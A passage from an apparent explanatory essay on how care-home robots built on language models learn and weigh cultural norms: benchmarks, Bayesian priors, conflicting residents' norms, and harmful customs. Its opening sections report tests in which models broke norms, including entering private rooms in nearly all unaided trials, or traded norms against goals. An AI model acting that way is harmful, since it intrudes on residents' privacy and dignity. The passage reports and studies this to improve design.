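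Knowing a norm is also different from noticing that it applies. The models in Zhao and colleagues' tests usually reached their goals and broke the norm on the way. To find out what was missing, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help with the same 550 tasks:

| Help given | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 24.5% | 23.1% |
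| A hint from a small model trained to spot norms in images | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant objects and people | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description didn't mention any norm, yet it helped almost as much as the rule. Retrieved norms hardly helped, though nobody had checked whether they were relevant. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the planner lacked relevant details of the scene more than general knowledge. But people wrote the descriptions, so they had already done the hardest part, which is choosing what to mention. A list of everything in the common room would probably have helped less than "eight people are watching the television".

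Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share of trials in which a model overlooked the norm fell from 47.3% without help to 12.5% when the rule was stated. But the share in which a model sacrificed the norm to the goal, or the goal to the norm, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. The most worrying result for a care home is that the models respected private rooms in only 0.7% of trials without help, and in 71.3% with the rule. Designers should therefore not rely on a model's general knowledge, or even a written reminder, to protect privacy in bedrooms and bathrooms.

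### Tests across cultures

*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) turns norms from three written collections, including the earlier benchmark NormAd, into 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in each pair differ in one detail. In a pair from Japan, a guest gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Four is offensive because the word for it sounds like the word for death, while three has no special meaning. A model has to label each image as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral, and a pair counts as correct only if both labels are right. Random guessing would get 11% of the pairs right. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, got 25.3%, and newer models may do better.

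Accuracy was lowest for sub-Saharan Africa, southern Asia and south-eastern Asia. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 45.3% when it read a description instead of seeing the image, so perception caused some of its errors, but most remained. Training on 64,000 synthetic images with explanations raised a small model's accuracy from 14.9% to 27.7%. It gained a lot in the regions where models had done worst, but its accuracy on Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

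The pair score is stricter than a robot needs, since a robot that mistakes a neutral plate for a meaningful one does no harm. But a robot must not miss offensive behaviour, and the three leading models were worst at detecting it. They scored 14 to 54 for inappropriate behaviour and 58 to 67 for significant behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Still images also leave out tone of voice. *VideoNorms* (2025) covers speech as well as gestures, but in only two cultures.

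Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested whether models can pick up a culture's norms from experience. A small language model talked to a character from one of five countries and wanted something from them. The character was supposed to grant it only if the model kept to a local norm, and not to explain the norm. A larger model, which also played the character, then scored the conversation as 1 (norm followed), 0 (partly followed) or −1 (violated). In the most successful version, the learner wrote down the norms it thought had applied and reread its notes before similar conversations. These are the average scores for the best learner, Gemma4-E4B:

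| | China | France | Japan | New Zealand | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| With notes, second and third rounds | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The notes also helped in situations the learner hadn't met before, by 0.12 points on average. Most of the six learners wrote notes that matched the real norms better for China and France than for New Zealand. All six still scored highest for New Zealand, probably because the models' default manners already suit it. Liu and colleagues then inverted some norms, so that people had to respect children instead of seniors, and hid the character's culture. In these 15 scenarios, where the learner's background knowledge was no use, the notes raised its score from −0.42 to −0.03, but it still broke slightly more norms than it followed.

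A robot would have a harder time because it doesn't get a score after every delivery. Most tests also cover only one part of its job. *AIRIS* (2026) describes several tests and notes that they generally treat recognising norms, planning, navigating and helping as separate problems. In one of them, EgoNormia, a model watches first-person video and chooses the next action.

### A confident prior from the wrong culture

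Cultures differ less than these scores might suggest. Eriksson and colleagues found that people in all 90 societies ranked everyday acts in roughly the same order of acceptability, and that the differences between societies were relatively small. A prior from another country is therefore often a fair starting point for a robot, but it does damage when it is wrong and the robot holds it with confidence.

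Suppose the robot learned its manners where people walk past one another's televisions freely, and it now works in a home where this is rude. The points are the same as before. If the robot is going to heed the residents' reaction, asking first spares it one bad crossing at most, so the question is worth 9 times the probability of the norm. With the earlier figures for detours (2.7 times as likely if the norm exists) and objections (to 80% of violations and 2% of permitted crossings), Bayes' rule gives:

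| Prior for the norm | Uncertainty (bits) | Value of asking first (points) | Detours needed to raise it above 0.1 | Probability after one objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 5 | 0.04 |

If the robot starts with a prior of 0.3 that a norm forbids crossing, it asks. With a prior of 0.02, it expects to gain less from asking than the half point it would lose, so it crosses without asking. It also sees little point in watching, because it thinks it has almost nothing left to learn. With a prior of 0.001, an objection raises its estimate only to 0.04, which is still below the 0.1 at which it should hold back, so it attributes the objection to a bad mood and crosses again. The robot reasons correctly at every step, and its only mistake is the prior.

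A better prior admits that the robot may be wrong about the culture:

P(norm) = sum over all cultures of P(culture) × P(norm | culture)

Suppose the robot gives its old culture a probability of 0.8 and another culture 0.2, and the television norm has a probability of 0.02 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The norm's overall probability is then about 0.2, so the robot asks. The robot can also use evidence about one norm to learn about another. If it sees visitors take off their shoes at the door, which 90% of homes in the second culture expect and 10% in the first, the probability of the second culture rises to 0.69. The probability of the television norm rises to 0.63, even though the robot has no new direct evidence about that norm.

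That inference is useful, but it can turn into stereotyping. A resident who left her country fifty years ago may keep few of its customs. Liu and colleagues had people from each country check a sample of their scenarios, and the checkers found stereotypes in 10% of the sample, mostly about the roles of Japanese women. The robot should therefore base its guess on what people in the home do, rather than on their names or faces, and treat the guess as a reason to ask.

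### Tight and loose cultures

Cultures also differ in how they treat people who break norms. In 2011, the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues distinguished tight cultures, which have strong norms and tolerate little deviance, from loose ones, which have weaker norms and tolerate more. A culture's tightness affects both what a robot can learn by trying an action and the consequences of trying it.

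Suppose a violation loses 10 points in a loose home and 30 in a tight one, and residents object to 20% of violations in the loose home and 80% in the tight one. The robot crosses until somebody objects. If there is a norm, it will commit about 4.9 violations in the loose home before it finds out or completes its 20 deliveries, and 1.25 in the tight one. With a prior of 0.3, the expected total is 0.7 points in the loose home and 3.1 in the tight one. Trying is therefore slightly better in the tight home, although each violation there is three times as bad. With this prior, trying is worthwhile as long as

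(penalty − 1) / share of violations that draw an objection < about 47

But a tight culture has more norms to break, so 0.3 is probably too low a prior there. At 0.5, trying in the tight home has an expected total of −8.1, while asking a half-point question and getting a reliable answer still yields 9.5. A tight household may also return the robot to the manufacturer after one offence, and then the robot learns the norm too late to use it.

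Watching is more useful in tighter cultures. If breaking the television norm is as bad for a carer as losing 4 points, rather than 2, she crosses only 5% of the time when the norm holds. Seeing three detours then raises the robot's probability that the norm holds from 0.3 to 0.95, which previously took four detours. Seeing one crossing lowers it from 0.3 to 0.03, rather than to 0.14. The robot should therefore watch and ask more in a tight culture, and try less.

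However, a designer shouldn't set all these norms by country. Eriksson and colleagues found that societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity had more permissive norms overall, but were less permissive towards inconsiderate behaviour. People in a country that is relaxed about swearing and kissing may still mind a good deal when a robot blocks their view.

### Whose norms count

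When people from several cultures share a room, a robot that knows each culture's norms still has to choose which to follow. Suppose two of the eight residents think it rude to walk in front of anybody, and the other six don't mind. A majority vote would let the robot cross, but it ignores how much each person minds. The robot could instead add up points. If each annoyed resident counts for 1.25 points, an eighth of the usual penalty, crossing loses 2.5 points and gains only 1, so the robot should go round. However, residents could sway this total by exaggerating how much they mind.

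The robot can often follow different norms for different residents. It can wait for an answer at one bedroom door and go in after knocking at another, or call one resident Margaret and the next Mrs Okafor. This works when only one person is affected. A list of residents' customs may reveal their religion, so the home has to protect the list.

In a shared room, the robot could obey every prohibition that anyone there holds. This rule is cautious and does little harm when the only result is a longer route, but it lets the most easily offended person decide for everyone. It also fails when people expect opposite things. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) lists privacy, family involvement and medical decisions among the matters on which cultures differ substantially. A daughter may expect the robot to tell her whether her mother has eaten, while the mother considers that private.

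One view is that the mother should decide, because the information is about her. A critic may object that this imposes one culture's idea of privacy on another, since some families make such decisions together. The robot can partly meet the objection by having a carer ask the mother whom she wants to keep informed. She can then name her daughter. This still gives the mother the last word, so it isn't neutral, but it lets the robot wait to share information that it couldn't take back.

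The manager may also claim the right to set the rules because she answers for everyone's safety, while residents can claim it because they live there. A sensible division would leave law and safety to the manager, shared rooms to the residents as a group, and private rooms and information to each resident. *ComBodied Agents* calls for participatory design, in which the people affected help to shape the system. This matters because a robot that learns from reactions gives most weight to the people who react most. A resident with advanced dementia may never object in a way the robot can recognise, so somebody has to speak for her.

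### When norms change

Norms can change within a lifetime. Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings, from 2023 and 2024, with ratings that Gelfand's team had collected about twenty years earlier. In all 22 societies they compared, people had become more accepting of crying, by an average of 0.56 points on a six-point scale. Acceptance of listening to music on headphones had risen by 0.48 points, while acceptance of flirting had fallen by 0.34 and of arguing by 0.31. The recent participants had an average age of 27, and more than half were students, so a robot that took its prior from them might misjudge what 85-year-olds find acceptable.

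A care home can change much faster, such as when three new residents arrive in one week. A robot that gives all its evidence equal weight adapts slowly. After 100 answers in favour of crossing, it needs 100 against before the average falls to one half. With the weights used earlier, 0.9 for the old value and 0.1 for the new answer, it needs only seven, but a single careless answer has far more influence.

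The robot can also let its certainty fade. If there is a chance h that a norm appears or disappears on any given day, then

P(tomorrow) = P(today) × (1 − h) + (1 − P(today)) × h

Suppose h is 0.01 and the robot's latest evidence puts the probability that a norm forbids crossing at 0.02. After ten days without new evidence, that probability passes 0.1, and the robot should hold back and ask again. When residents move in or out, the robot should raise h for a few days.

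Learning changed norms conflicts with the methods that prevent forgetting. If the robot keeps training on last year's images, it will keep last year's ratings, and Karpinski and colleagues' measure counts any loss of accuracy on those ratings as a failure. But in a home where the norms have changed, the robot needs to forget some of the old ratings. It should date its stored examples and drop those that recent evidence contradicts.

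### Norms that harm someone

A social norm can be cruel. Suppose most residents of a care home look down on a woman because of where she comes from, and expect her to get her tea last. They go along with this, expect one another to, and frown at a carer who serves her first. On Bicchieri's account this is a social norm, and a robot that learns by watching will pick it up as it would any other norm.

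Some people would say that the robot should comply because it is a guest in the home and understands little of the residents' history. Its makers' idea of harm may itself be a local norm, which they would be imposing on thousands of homes at once. This argument has some merit. A robot may see carers pass over one resident at lunch every day for a month and conclude that they are neglecting her, when she is fasting for Ramadan. If it brought her a meal, it would break a norm that protects her.

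But deferring to the group isn't neutral either. The woman who gets cold tea also belongs to the home, and a robot that serves her last sides with the others against her. Cultures also agree in part about what harms other people. When Eriksson and colleagues split their societies into more and less individualistic halves, the two halves agreed closely on which acts are inconsiderate, with a correlation of 0.92. Those were everyday acts, such as laughing out loud in a library, so the result is weak evidence of agreement on serious harm.

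The two cases differ in what the person affected wants. The fasting resident wants the carers to pass her over, and the other woman doesn't want to wait. So the robot should find out what the person wants, through a carer if a direct question would embarrass her. Consent separates most customs from most mistreatment, but it doesn't settle every case, since people who have been badly treated for years may say that they don't mind.

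If the robot still thinks the norm is harmful, it can decline to take part without trying to reform anybody. For example, it can serve the tea in the order of the armchairs, without comment, and tell the manager what it has seen. Reprimanding the residents would be riskier because it would do more damage if the robot had misunderstood. When the harm is serious, such as when carers habitually ignore one resident's call button, the robot should answer the call itself or fetch help at once, whatever the local custom.

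Somebody still has to decide which harms justify declining. If the designers write a long list, they will override harmless customs, but a robot left to decide for itself may learn its list from the people doing the harm. A short published list, written with the help of residents and their families, would be easier to defend. It would cover harms such as neglect, humiliation and discrimination. The methods for resolving conflicts between norms can then rank this list above anything the robot learns locally.
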